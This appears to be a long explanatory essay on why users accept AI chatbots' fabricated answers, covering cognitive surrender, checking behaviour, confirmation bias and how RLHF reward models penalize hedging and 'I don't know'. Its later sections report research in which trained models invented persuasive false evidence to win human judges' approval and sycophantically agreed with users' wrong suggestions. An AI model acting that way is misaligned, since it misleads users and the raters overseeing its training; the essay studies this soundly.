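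Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" replies less when the model was available, because the temptation to use a ready answer would weaken the incentive. None of the three studies confirmed this. In Study 3, payment raised the share of "I don't know" replies by about 9 percentage points without the model and 6 points with it. But the data are compatible with the effect of payment being anywhere from 11 points smaller to 5 points larger when the model was available, so the study could have missed a modest interaction.

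The result also depends on how we measure the increase. In Study 3, payment more than quadrupled the share of "I don't know" replies among people with the model, from 1.7% to 7.8%, but raised it by less than a third among people without the model. In relative terms, payment therefore had a larger effect when the model was available, the opposite of the prediction. People with both the model and payment were still far less willing to admit ignorance than people with neither.

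These experiments measured whether users said "I don't know", not how they would rate an assistant that said it. Participants might have been annoyed with a model that admitted ignorance, even though it would have helped them. They would probably have done about as well as the people who answered alone, who got about two to four times as many questions right.

All six questions were also about films, and the researchers chose a model that would get them wrong. Newer models they tried were frequently right on every question except one about a character's car. So we don't know whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually right. Giving an answer might then be sensible.

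### Puzzles that people could solve themselves

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People can work out the correct answers by thinking, unlike the colour of a film costume. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Anyone can check an answer to this puzzle in a few seconds without another source.

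Across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with a correct chatbot than with no chatbot, and 15 points lower with an incorrect one. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

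Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI model's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own judgement. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person gives a tool a specific task but still directs the reasoning. Someone who uses a calculator to work out a restaurant tip is offloading the arithmetic, but will still notice if the tip comes out larger than the bill.

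Surrender can make people more accurate overall if the chatbot is right often enough, even if it makes them less accurate on the questions the chatbot gets wrong. At the rates in the first experiment, the chatbot would help on average if it was right more than 37.5% of the time (25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625), assuming people kept using it in the same way.

The second experiment put participants under time pressure, which made thinking harder. In the third, participants were paid for right answers and told after each question whether they had been correct, which gave them a reason to think. Both changes affected how well people did without the chatbot, but its wrong answers still reduced accuracy. People therefore accept wrong answers even when they are not rushed, and payment and feedback do not fully prevent this.

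### How often people check

Outside experiments, people can compare a chatbot's answer with other sources, and *The Decision to Verify* tested whether they do. Each of 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

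People still relied on wrong answers even when they could search the web. Some checked every answer, in some cases because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never checked. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, and less on the answer itself. This is a poor way to decide, because people who never check miss every error and those who always check waste time on right answers.

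The experiment may underestimate how much people check when an answer matters. Participants received 10 pence for each question they answered, so checking took time and apparently earned them nothing.

Earlier research is mixed on whether checking less does harm. According to *The Decision to Verify*, Kim and colleagues found that people with access to AI checked medical answers significantly less and performed worse. But Kaiser and colleagues found that people who used a chatbot to choose between several options visited fewer websites without making worse choices.

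Checking everything would also be unrealistic. In one analysis of information-seeking conversations, 88% of the messages contained a claim worth checking. Checking doesn't always work, either. Aslett and colleagues found that searching online to evaluate news stories made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading ones as true. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search were not. Someone who has found that searching rarely settles a question may have good reason not to check.

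### Trust or saved effort

People may accept an AI model's answer because they trust the model, not because they want to avoid work. Checking seems pointless to someone who believes the model is right, even if they enjoy checking. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether their results come from trust, from avoiding effort, or from fluent answers that stop people noticing their own doubt.

Participants' confidence ratings fit the trust explanation well. Paid participants with access to the model were about 74% confident in their answers, far above the 50% at which answering would break even. They were right to answer by their own estimate, but they overestimated the chance that the answer was correct.

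Effort aversion alone can't explain why these participants stopped saying "I don't know", because leaving the answer blank took the least work. Most instead asked for advice, read it and typed an answer, so they evidently wanted to give one. Effort aversion could still explain why they copied the model's answer instead of searching their memory.

When people were paid for accuracy, they asked the model less often and got more questions right, which suggests that some of them could have done better without payment but had not tried. This is harder to explain by trust, because people who relied on the model only because they thought it was accurate would have had no reason to use it less. Payment could also have made people think harder about whether a chatbot would know such details, or look for answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

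Shaw and Nave found that people surrendered more if they trusted AI more or had a lower need for cognition. This suggests that both trust and effort matter, but it can't show how much each contributes. A person who dislikes thinking may come to trust a chatbot because it gives them an excuse not to check.

The link between trust and checking in *The Decision to Verify* has the same problem. Its comparison of chatbot styles is more informative, because the researchers randomly gave people either a warm chatbot or a neutral one. People given the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. Since a friendly tone doesn't make an answer harder to check, effort is unlikely to explain the difference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether such human-like cues cause cognitive surrender.

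An experiment could separate trust from effort by varying both at random. Researchers could tell some participants that the model had been right on nine out of ten similar questions, and others that it had been right on five out of ten. They could then give half of each group a link to the relevant source and let the other half search for it. If effort matters, people with the link should check more often than people who were told the same accuracy but had to search. Adding a condition in which the model says "I don't know" would show whether people mind that answer less when they can open the source with one click.

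Neither explanation easily accounts for the choices in the experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues. Participants knew that one reply was false, so they had no reason to trust it. Choosing it didn't save them any work either, because they had no use for the answer. In the version with a possible delay, the admission of ignorance even led to less waiting on average, so anyone avoiding effort should have preferred it.

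People may prefer replies that look complete out of habit, even when there is no work to avoid, because such replies usually let them stop working in everyday use. Eight of the 12 people who had noticed no difference between the decks still chose the easier one more often, so a preference for less effort doesn't have to be deliberate. But choosing that deck did save them effort each time, so we can't tell from their choices whether they would still prefer it if it saved them none.

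## How prior belief and saved effort combine

Confirmation bias and effort aversion can each lead people to accept a false answer, and each can make the other worse. Users look again at an answer that clashes with what they already believe, but they don't suspect one that fits, so they make no effort to check it. "I don't know" is less appealing than an answer that fits, because it neither supports the belief nor saves the user any work.

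Suppose someone planning a trip thinks a museum is open on Mondays and asks a chatbot. If the reply is "yes", they book the train. If it is "no", they check the museum's website before changing their plans. If it is "I don't know", they also have to check the website.

### When a check is worth the trouble

Let *k* again be the cost of a check that always reveals the truth, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *q* the chance that the user will be wrong without a check. The check prevents an average loss of *qL*, so it pays when

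*k* < *qL*.

Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and the user is 80% sure that the museum is open. If the chatbot says "yes", either both are right (probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The chance of error is then 0.04/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.06. If the chatbot says "no", one of them must be wrong, and since they are equally reliable, the chance that it's the chatbot is 0.5.

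Suppose a mistake is 10 times as bad as the effort of checking, whether it leads to a wasted journey or a missed visit. After a "yes", a check would prevent an average loss of only 0.6 times that effort, so it isn't worth doing, but after a "no" it would prevent an average loss of 5 times the effort. Someone who checks only the answers they disagree with is therefore not necessarily biased.

The result depends on how sure the user is at first. The table gives the chance of error for a user who accepts whichever answer is more likely. With the values assumed here for the effort of checking and the harm of an error, checking is worthwhile wherever that chance is above 10%.

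| How sure the user is | Chatbot agrees | Chatbot disagrees | Chatbot says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 27% | 40% |
| 80% | 6% | 50% | 20% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 17% | 5% |

Bias enters when people are surer than their evidence justifies. Suppose a user is 95% sure but has evidence that warrants only 60%. When the chatbot agrees, the user puts the chance of error at 1.3% and sees no reason to check. The warranted figure is 14%, so checking would have prevented an average loss of 1.4 for an effort of 1. If the chatbot admitted ignorance, the user still wouldn't check, because they would put the chance of error at only 5%. Only a contradiction would prompt them to check, and if they were more than about 97% sure, they would dismiss even that as the chatbot's mistake.

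The calculation also holds only if the chatbot's errors are independent of the user's. If the chatbot just repeats what the question suggests, its "yes" is no evidence, and the user who was 80% sure still has a 20% chance of being wrong. That user expects to lose 0.6 on average by not checking, but actually loses 2 on average. If the chatbot had said "I don't know", the user would have checked and lost 1 by doing so. The honest reply is therefore better for the user by 1 on average, even though the fabricated one looks better by 0.4.

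### Harder scrutiny for unwelcome claims

Experiments confirm that people examine unwelcome claims more closely. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had people judge a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to an account quoted by the blog Decision Science News, people who disliked the student "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day". They needed less evidence to reach the conclusion they preferred.

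In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) measured how long this scrutiny takes and what people do with the time. They first surveyed students at the University of Michigan about issues such as the death penalty and hitting children. A few weeks later, 54 of the students read 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because it might kill innocent people. The researchers told the students to judge whether the conclusion followed from the premise, regardless of whether it was true.

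On five of the seven issues, students with strong views spent significantly longer reading arguments against their position than arguments for it, and rated the opposing arguments significantly weaker, at roughly half the strength. The two exceptions were executing minors and checking drivers' blood alcohol.

The students then had three minutes per issue to list the thoughts that came to mind about one of the conclusions. When they disagreed with it, they mostly listed objections. Edwards and Smith propose that only an unwelcome argument prompts people to deliberately search their memory for material that undermines it.

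Under the checking model, people should spend the extra time, but on a different kind of search. A useful check, such as looking at a museum's website, can either support the answer or contradict it. People who search their memory for objections will nearly always find some, so a user who checks this way may reject a chatbot's correct answer even after a good deal of thought.

### Time pressure and cognitive load

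If checking a claim takes effort, people should rely more on their prior beliefs when effort is harder. Psychologists have tested this with syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion may or may not follow from two premises. People tend to accept a conclusion because it is believable, an error known as belief bias. When participants had only 10 seconds for each syllogism, belief bias increased substantially and they made fewer logically correct decisions.

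In *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, De Neys used memory load instead of a deadline. Before each syllogism, some of the 308 students saw a pattern of dots for less than a second and had to remember it while they reasoned. Logic and belief conflicted in half of the problems and agreed in the other half. An example of a conflict is "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk", which is valid but has a false conclusion.

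Having to remember a complex dot pattern did not affect students' performance on problems where belief and logic agreed. Where they conflicted, it lowered performance by 13% among students with the best working memory and 22% among those with the worst, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. If the same holds for judging a chatbot's answers, a distracted user will do about as well as usual when their prior belief is right, but will miss more errors when it is wrong.

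However, logical answers do not always take longer than belief-based ones. Thompson (2018) cites experiments in which people gave logically correct answers even under a very tight deadline. Cognitive load may therefore interfere mainly with choosing between two conflicting answers that have already come to mind.

Making people read more slowly can weaken confirmation bias. In two experiments in *Disfluency disrupts the confirmation bias* (Hernandez and Preston, 2013), people read arguments about a subject on which they already had a view, such as capital punishment or a defendant's guilt. Those who read the arguments in a difficult font supported their own side less afterwards. The font had no such effect on people under cognitive load, according to the abstract as quoted by the blogger Patrick Durusau. This is some of the most direct evidence that overcoming a prior belief takes mental capacity.

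The proposed explanation is that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully, but later evidence is against it. Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined data from 16 experiments and found no sign that difficult fonts improve performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles Shaw and Nave adapted. The font may have changed opinions in some other way, or the original effect may have been partly luck.

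### Whether people believe by default

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued, more radically, that people automatically believe whatever they understand and need effort only to reject it afterwards. He called this view Spinozan, after the philosopher Spinoza. He attributed to Descartes the alternative view that people can understand a claim without yet believing or disbelieving it.

*Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) describes a 1990 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues. Participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A tica is a fox", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded, and they had to respond to it as fast as they could. When there was no tone, they later recalled the label correctly for 55% of true statements and 55% of false ones. When there was a tone, they did so for 58% of true statements but only 35%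 of false ones.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone showed in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993) that such errors can affect decisions. Participants read crime reports that included statements marked as false, then recommended a prison sentence. According to the website Read the Sequences, undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look milder. Distracted readers recommended nearly twice as long a sentence in the first case as in the second.

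If Gilbert is right, a busy user could believe a fabricated answer even when it comes with a warning, though later experiments have found important exceptions. Hasson and colleagues pointed out that learning that a tica is not a fox tells a person almost nothing, so there is little to remember except the label "false". Learning that someone does not own a television is more informative, and an interruption did not make people worse at remembering which statements of this kind were false.

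Many fabricated answers are of the first, riskier kind. "PGGB is not an investment fund" leaves many possibilities for what PGGB is, so a distracted reader may forget the "not" and remember PGGB as an investment fund. A fabricated "yes" to a yes/no question should be easier to reject, because if "yes" is wrong, the answer is "no".

*Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with claims that varied in plausibility. People did not show Gilbert's bias towards "true" when the claims were implausible, and those under cognitive load seemed to take such claims as false from the start. Prior belief therefore seems to act before any effortful check, as the joint mechanism requires, and to make plausible claims easier to accept.

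Some of the apparent belief may also be guessing. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, showed 82 students silent videos of people speaking, each followed by the word "Truth" or "Lie". A tone interrupted some of the trials. Participants who later had to choose between "truth" and "lie" chose "truth" too often on the interrupted trials, as Gilbert would predict. The bias did not appear among participants who could also answer "unsure". The interruptions apparently left people undecided, and they guessed "truth" because most people tell the truth most of the time.

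False information also appears to affect people who aren't distracted. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, had 74 students listen to crime reports in which one voice read true statements and another read false ones. Half of the students also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir*. The false statements influenced both groups' judgments of the criminals, by 0.48 standard deviations with the counting task and 0.57 without it. So giving readers more time and quiet would not fully protect them.

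### Too little reasoning or reasoning towards a wish

Researchers disagree about why people don't examine claims they welcome. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people mostly reason too little. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor whose explanation appears in Mooney's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, stresses that people reason towards the conclusions they want. If Pennycook and Rand are right, more reflective people should be less biased, whereas if Kahan is right, they should be better at defending what they already believe.

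The syllogism experiments favour the first view, since students with more working memory and no load did best on the conflict problems. Kunda's (1990) review of motivated reasoning also concludes that people who want to be accurate put in more effort and attend more carefully to relevant information. This agrees with what Marcoccia and colleagues found when they paid participants for right answers.

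Research on political beliefs gives more support to the second view. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, had people read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants argued against claims they disliked and uncritically accepted those they liked, and their attitudes became more extreme. This was especially true of those who knew most about politics, so ignorance or a lack of practice thinking about politics can't explain it.

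The experiment by Edwards and Smith is harder to assign to either side. The students worked hardest on the arguments they disliked, so they weren't simply lazy, but the researchers leave open whether they looked for objections because they wanted to win. Someone with no stake in a claim might also look for objections if the claim seemed strange.

The two views make different predictions in the checking model. Laziness means a high *k*, the effort of checking, while motivation adds a value, *r*, to keeping one's belief. If the chatbot agrees with the user, a check can only take the belief away, so it seems worthwhile only when *k* < *q*(*L* − *r*). If the chatbot disagrees and the user would otherwise accept its answer, a check might let the user keep the belief, and the condition becomes *k* < *q*(*L* + *r*). A user who is merely lazy will therefore check a welcome answer if checking takes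 no effort, but a user for whom *r* is greater than *L* won't check it even then.

Each account is probably right about a different kind of question. Hardly anyone cares whether whales can walk or what PGGB stands for, so *r* is close to 0 and a check that takes less effort should help. A person who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister may have an *r* much larger than any loss they foresee.

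### Pathologists with an AI model and a timer

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tested belief and time pressure together among people using AI for a task from their own work. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the estimates with a real AI model's prediction beside each image. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made realistic errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second timer and began to blur shortly before it ran out.

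The researchers expected pathologists to follow the model more closely when it made the same mistake they had made earlier, and expected time pressure to strengthen this effect. To test the first prediction, they estimated how much each final estimate depended on the model and how much on the pathologist's first estimate.

| Distance between the model and the first estimate | Weight on the model | Weight on the first estimate | Confidence (1 to 5) |
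|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points or less | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3.24 |

The comparison that the paper interprets as confirmation bias is unfair because the cases in the two rows were selected differently. Every case had a wrong first estimate and a wrong final estimate, but only the first row was further limited to cases where the model was also wrong and all three errors were in the same direction. Selecting cases by their outcomes can by itself create a difference in weights. The two numbers in the first row are also so close that it is hard to tell which one a pathologist was following. A simpler measure of reliance, which runs from 0 to 1, shows a smaller gap, 0.55 compared with 0.49.

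Becoming more confident when another source agrees is reasonable up to a point, as the museum example showed. It did harm here because the pathologist and the model had made the same mistake. Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which almost no physicians revised a wrong diagnosis that an AI system had confirmed. These cases made up two thirds of the errors in that study.

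Time pressure significantly increased reliance on the model, from 0.49 to 0.55. But the link the researchers had used as a sign of confirmation bias became weaker, contrary to their prediction. For every extra point between the first estimate and the model's prediction, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from that prediction without the timer and 0.56 points further with it. The researchers suggest that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of looking for oneself, had taken over from confirmation bias.

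They did not test whether the fall from 0.65 to 0.56 was more than chance, and much of it may follow from the rise in reliance. Someone who treats welcome and unwelcome predictions alike, and always gives the model a weight of 0.49, will end up 0.51 points further from its prediction for every extra point of initial distance. If the weight rises to 0.55, that figure falls to 0.45. This drop of 0.06 is two thirds of the one observed. The comparison is approximate because the two measures cover different sets of cases, but the result is only weak evidence that hurrying people reduces their confirmation bias.

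Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Ask and Granhag in which criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs under time pressure, and one by Salman and colleagues in which time pressure did not significantly increase software testers' confirmation bias.

The checking model suggests why the results might differ. The user who is 80% sure would gain an average of 0.6 by checking an agreeable answer and 5 by checking a contrary one. Both answers are worth checking if *k* is 0.3, only the contrary one is if *k* is 1, and neither is if *k* is 6. Time pressure that raises *k* from 0.3 to 1 therefore gives the user a reason to check only the contrary answer, and raising *k* further to 6 removes that difference.

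The effect of pressure also depends on what people can fall back on when they stop checking. Someone judging a syllogism has only their own belief, so pressure makes them rely on it more. A pathologist who sees an AI model's prediction can rely on that instead, as can anyone reading a chatbot's answer.

### Adding "I don't know"

None of the experiments described so far varied prior belief, effort and an admission of ignorance together.

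| Study | Prior belief | Effort | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Neys | Agreed or conflicted with logic | Memory load | No |
| Hernandez and Preston | Existing or assigned by the researchers | Difficult font, load | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | First estimate | Time pressure | No |
| Street and Kingstone | No | Load | Some participants could answer "unsure" |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | No | Payment for accuracy | All participants could say it |
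| Nahar and colleagues | No | No | The AI system refused some questions |

Street and Kingstone come close, but, like Marcoccia and colleagues, they studied people who could admit ignorance themselves, not people who received an admission.

An experiment varying all three could test the checking model's predictions. For the user who is 80% sure, the burden is the effort of checking or, if a check isn't worthwhile, the average loss from going without. When a check takes 1 unit of effort, the burden is 0.6 after an agreeable answer and 1 after either a contrary answer or "I don't know". When a check takes 3 units, the burden is still 0.6 after an agreeable answer, but it rises to 2 after "I don't know" and 3 after a contrary answer. The model therefore predicts that tired or hurried users will mind an admission of ignorance more than rested users do, but will prefer it to being contradicted.

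## How ratings teach models to answer anyway

A fabricated answer usually misleads only the hurried user who accepts it, but if a hurried rater prefers it, developers may use that choice to train a model that many other people rely on. Raters are often in a hurry. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that feedback frequently comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only about a minute on it.

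### From a choice to a habit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and pick one from each. Developers train a reward model on these choices to give higher scores to the kinds of replies people picked. They then train the language model to write replies that score higher, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model.

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person will choose the first reply over the second:

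*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)).

Here *d* is the first reply's score minus the second's, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. If the scores are equal, *P* is 0.5. Fitting the reward model works backwards from the choices to the scores, using *d* = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). Participants on Mechanical Turk chose the false reply over the admission of ignorance 69.6% of the time, so the false reply's score would be higher by ln(0.696/0.304), or about 0.83.

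*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the standard solution for ideal training on such scores. Training would multiply the odds of the first reply against the second by exp(*d*/*w*), where *w* is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. With a weight of 0.1, the odds of the falsehood increase by a factor of about 3,900. The table shows the effect on a model that originally gives the false reply 1% of the time and admits ignorance the other 99%.

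| Penalty weight (*w*) | Odds of the falsehood multiplied by | Share of false replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 63 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 3,900 | 98% |

About 30% of the choices favoured honesty, but the trained model would be honest only 2% of the time. Training pushes the model towards whichever reply scores higher rather than reproducing the mix of opinions among raters, and a weaker penalty strengthens this effect.

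The figure of 3,900 is a high-end illustration, not a forecast. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training, but real reward models learn from a limited number of choices, and real training stops well short of the ideal. The example also allows only two replies, although a real model might give a correct or partial answer that scores higher than either. It applies the preferences of 71 people to every question and leaves out any other training that rewards accuracy. However, the figure could be too low in one respect, because the participants knew which reply was false, and raters who believe a fabricated answer might choose it even more often.

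Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that reinforcement learning succeeds only if the original model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour. Models readily fabricate answers, so training can reinforce that behaviour. Honesty could be harder to reinforce, because a model that almost never writes "I don't know" gives the developer few such replies to reward.

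### Training favours the most convincing fabrications

Raters reject some fabricated answers as absurd, which can pull the average score of false answers below that of "I don't know" even when most of them beat it. Suppose a model has ten equally likely false answers to a question. Nine each beat "I don't know" in 60% of comparisons, while the tenth is ridiculous and wins only 1%. On a log-odds scale, the nine each score 0.41 above "I don't know" and the tenth scores 4.6 below it, so the average false answer scores about 0.1 below it.

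Even so, strong training would make the model fabricate more. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the ridiculous answer would almost disappear, but each of the other nine would become about 58 times as likely relative to the admission. The odds of a false answer would rise about 52-fold. Raters who catch only obvious fabrications therefore teach the model to produce ones that are harder to spot.

Shapira and colleagues tested part of this theory on sycophancy, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies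 made the final answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and more truthful on the others.

### Doubt in older preference data

Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias against doubt in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. In paired comparisons, replies that expressed doubt were chosen 9% less often than replies that expressed neither doubt nor certainty, and 8% less often than replies that expressed certainty.

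The raters chose plain text 9% more often than replies that expressed certainty with phrases such as "I'm certain", so a model could satisfy them just by leaving out its doubts. Readers would probably still take its answers as confident, as they did with Marvin's plain statements.

The bias in these choices was small. If "9% less often" means that replies expressing doubt won about 45.5% of the comparisons and plain ones 54.5%, the difference in scores would be 0.18. Ideal training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would then multiply the odds of a plain reply by about 6, not 3,900. The comparison also doesn't hold content constant, so replies that express doubt may be wrong more often, and raters may have had good reason to reject some of them.

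The reward model trained on these collections had a far stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues used it to score openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those that expressed certainty 0.82, and those that expressed doubt −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings predicts that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, far more often than the raters did. But the model was trained on complete replies, so its scores for unfinished sentences may exaggerate how it would treat real answers.

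Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. The GPT-3 models without RLHF expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the one with RLHF expressed certainty more often. Llama 2 models changed in the same direction. This suggests that the bias affected what the models wrote. But the raters' choices don't explain why explicit certainty became more common, since the raters preferred plain text.

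### Newer reward models and hedged answers

The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, but newer models still show the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and several near the top of a public ranking. They gave each model right and wrong answers to questions about maths, common sense and general knowledge. Some answers were direct ("The answer is...") and others began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

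A good reward model should score a direct right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer lowest. But in 19 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. On school maths problems, the model with the best overall ranking scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct wrong one only 0.7% of the time.

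Hedging could also make a right answer score lower than a wrong one. The share of comparisons in which the right answer scored higher fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when it was hedged.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged (percentage points) | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, the older model | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
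| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The older model's accuracy fell least, but mainly because it was already low. On some maths questions, that model did no better than chance even when the answers weren't hedged. The newer models can often pick out the right answer, but still score it below a wrong one when the right answer is worded with doubt.

### Removing the penalty for hedging

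Fein and colleagues found a way to correct this without retraining the reward models. Before a reward model scores a reply, it represents the reply as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took pairs of replies that differed only in whether they were hedged, averaged the activations for the hedged and unhedged replies separately, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the activations that corresponds to hedging. They then removed the part of each new reply's activations that lay along this direction, and the model computed its score from the rest.

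Suppose a reply had only two activations, 3 and 4, and hedging affected only the first. Removing the direction would change them to 0 and 4, so a hedged reply and a direct one with the same content would get the same score. In a real model, hedging affects many activations. If **h** is the list of activations and **p** is the direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected list is **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**, where **p** · **h** measures how far the reply lies along the direction.

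The correction almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on hedged right answers. Hedged wrong answers now scored above direct wrong ones in 44–83% of comparisons, depending on the model and the questions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

But the correction also weakened a justified preference. When the newer models could identify the right answer, they scored its direct version above its hedged version at least 85% of the time before the correction, and between 56% and 77% of the time after it. A language model trained with the corrected scores might therefore hedge on questions it could answer plainly.

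In a related test, the researchers labelled answers "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" and checked whether the reward models favoured high confidence for correct answers. Removing the directions for these labels more than doubled one model's correlation between confidence and correctness, from 0.18 to 0.39. The correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for the model that had been best calibrated, apparently because its response to the labels had contained useful information. Removing only half of the component left that model's correlation unchanged.

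The method did not fix sycophancy. Even on questions they could otherwise get right, the reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24–63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to accept a user's correct suggestion. Agreement seems harder to separate from useful information than a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

Fein and colleagues did not test replies such as "I don't know", which, unlike hedged answers, give the reward model no answer to score. If the reward model also penalizes the missing answer, removing its penalty for doubtful phrases may do little to raise the scores of these replies. The researchers also did not train a language model using the corrected scores for hedging, so the correction's effect on what a chatbot writes is unknown.

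### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. In one task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a small DeepSeek model wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the arguments and gave them three minutes for each. They also hired 10 students to judge the programs and gave them ten minutes for each. Judges earned more for correct decisions.

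After training, the judges approved more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more accurate. They also accepted far more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
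| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the judges still used the full three minutes on the passages, and they spent slightly longer on the programs than before. The Llama model had made up evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense. Afterwards, it invented more persuasive support, such as economic statistics in an argument about academic publishing. The statistics convinced one judge, who cited them as a reason.

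These results probably overstate the effect of ordinary training. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The reward model was not given the passages at all, so it couldn't identify the right answers. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, but their paper does not mention the limits.

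The critics repeated the training with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena, but used full passages, a newer Llama model and different prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly while the reward rose. That pattern did not return when they cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges, so it is unknown whether the new model's remaining wrong answers were also more convincing.

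The flaw makes the experiment a poor guide to training in general, but a fairly good imitation of the situation that leads to fabricated answers. The model lacks the information, the judge can't easily check its answer, and the model can raise its score only by arguing persuasively. The model had to pick one of two answers. If it could have replied "I don't know", the outcome would have depended on how the reward model scored that reply.

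Developers can also penalize convincing errors directly. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used 2,728 examples of questions about images to separate the errors people notice easily from those they tend to miss. The researchers then trained models with larger penalties for wrong answers to questions on which people were bad at spotting errors. This raised accuracy on those questions by about 6 to 10 percentage points compared with training that rewarded only accuracy.

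### Guessing without any raters

Models would fabricate answers even if nobody rated their answers. They first learn to predict the next word, and this training rewards a plausible continuation whether or not it is true. The text they learn from also has gaps and errors. Many benchmarks give developers a further reason to prefer a model that guesses.

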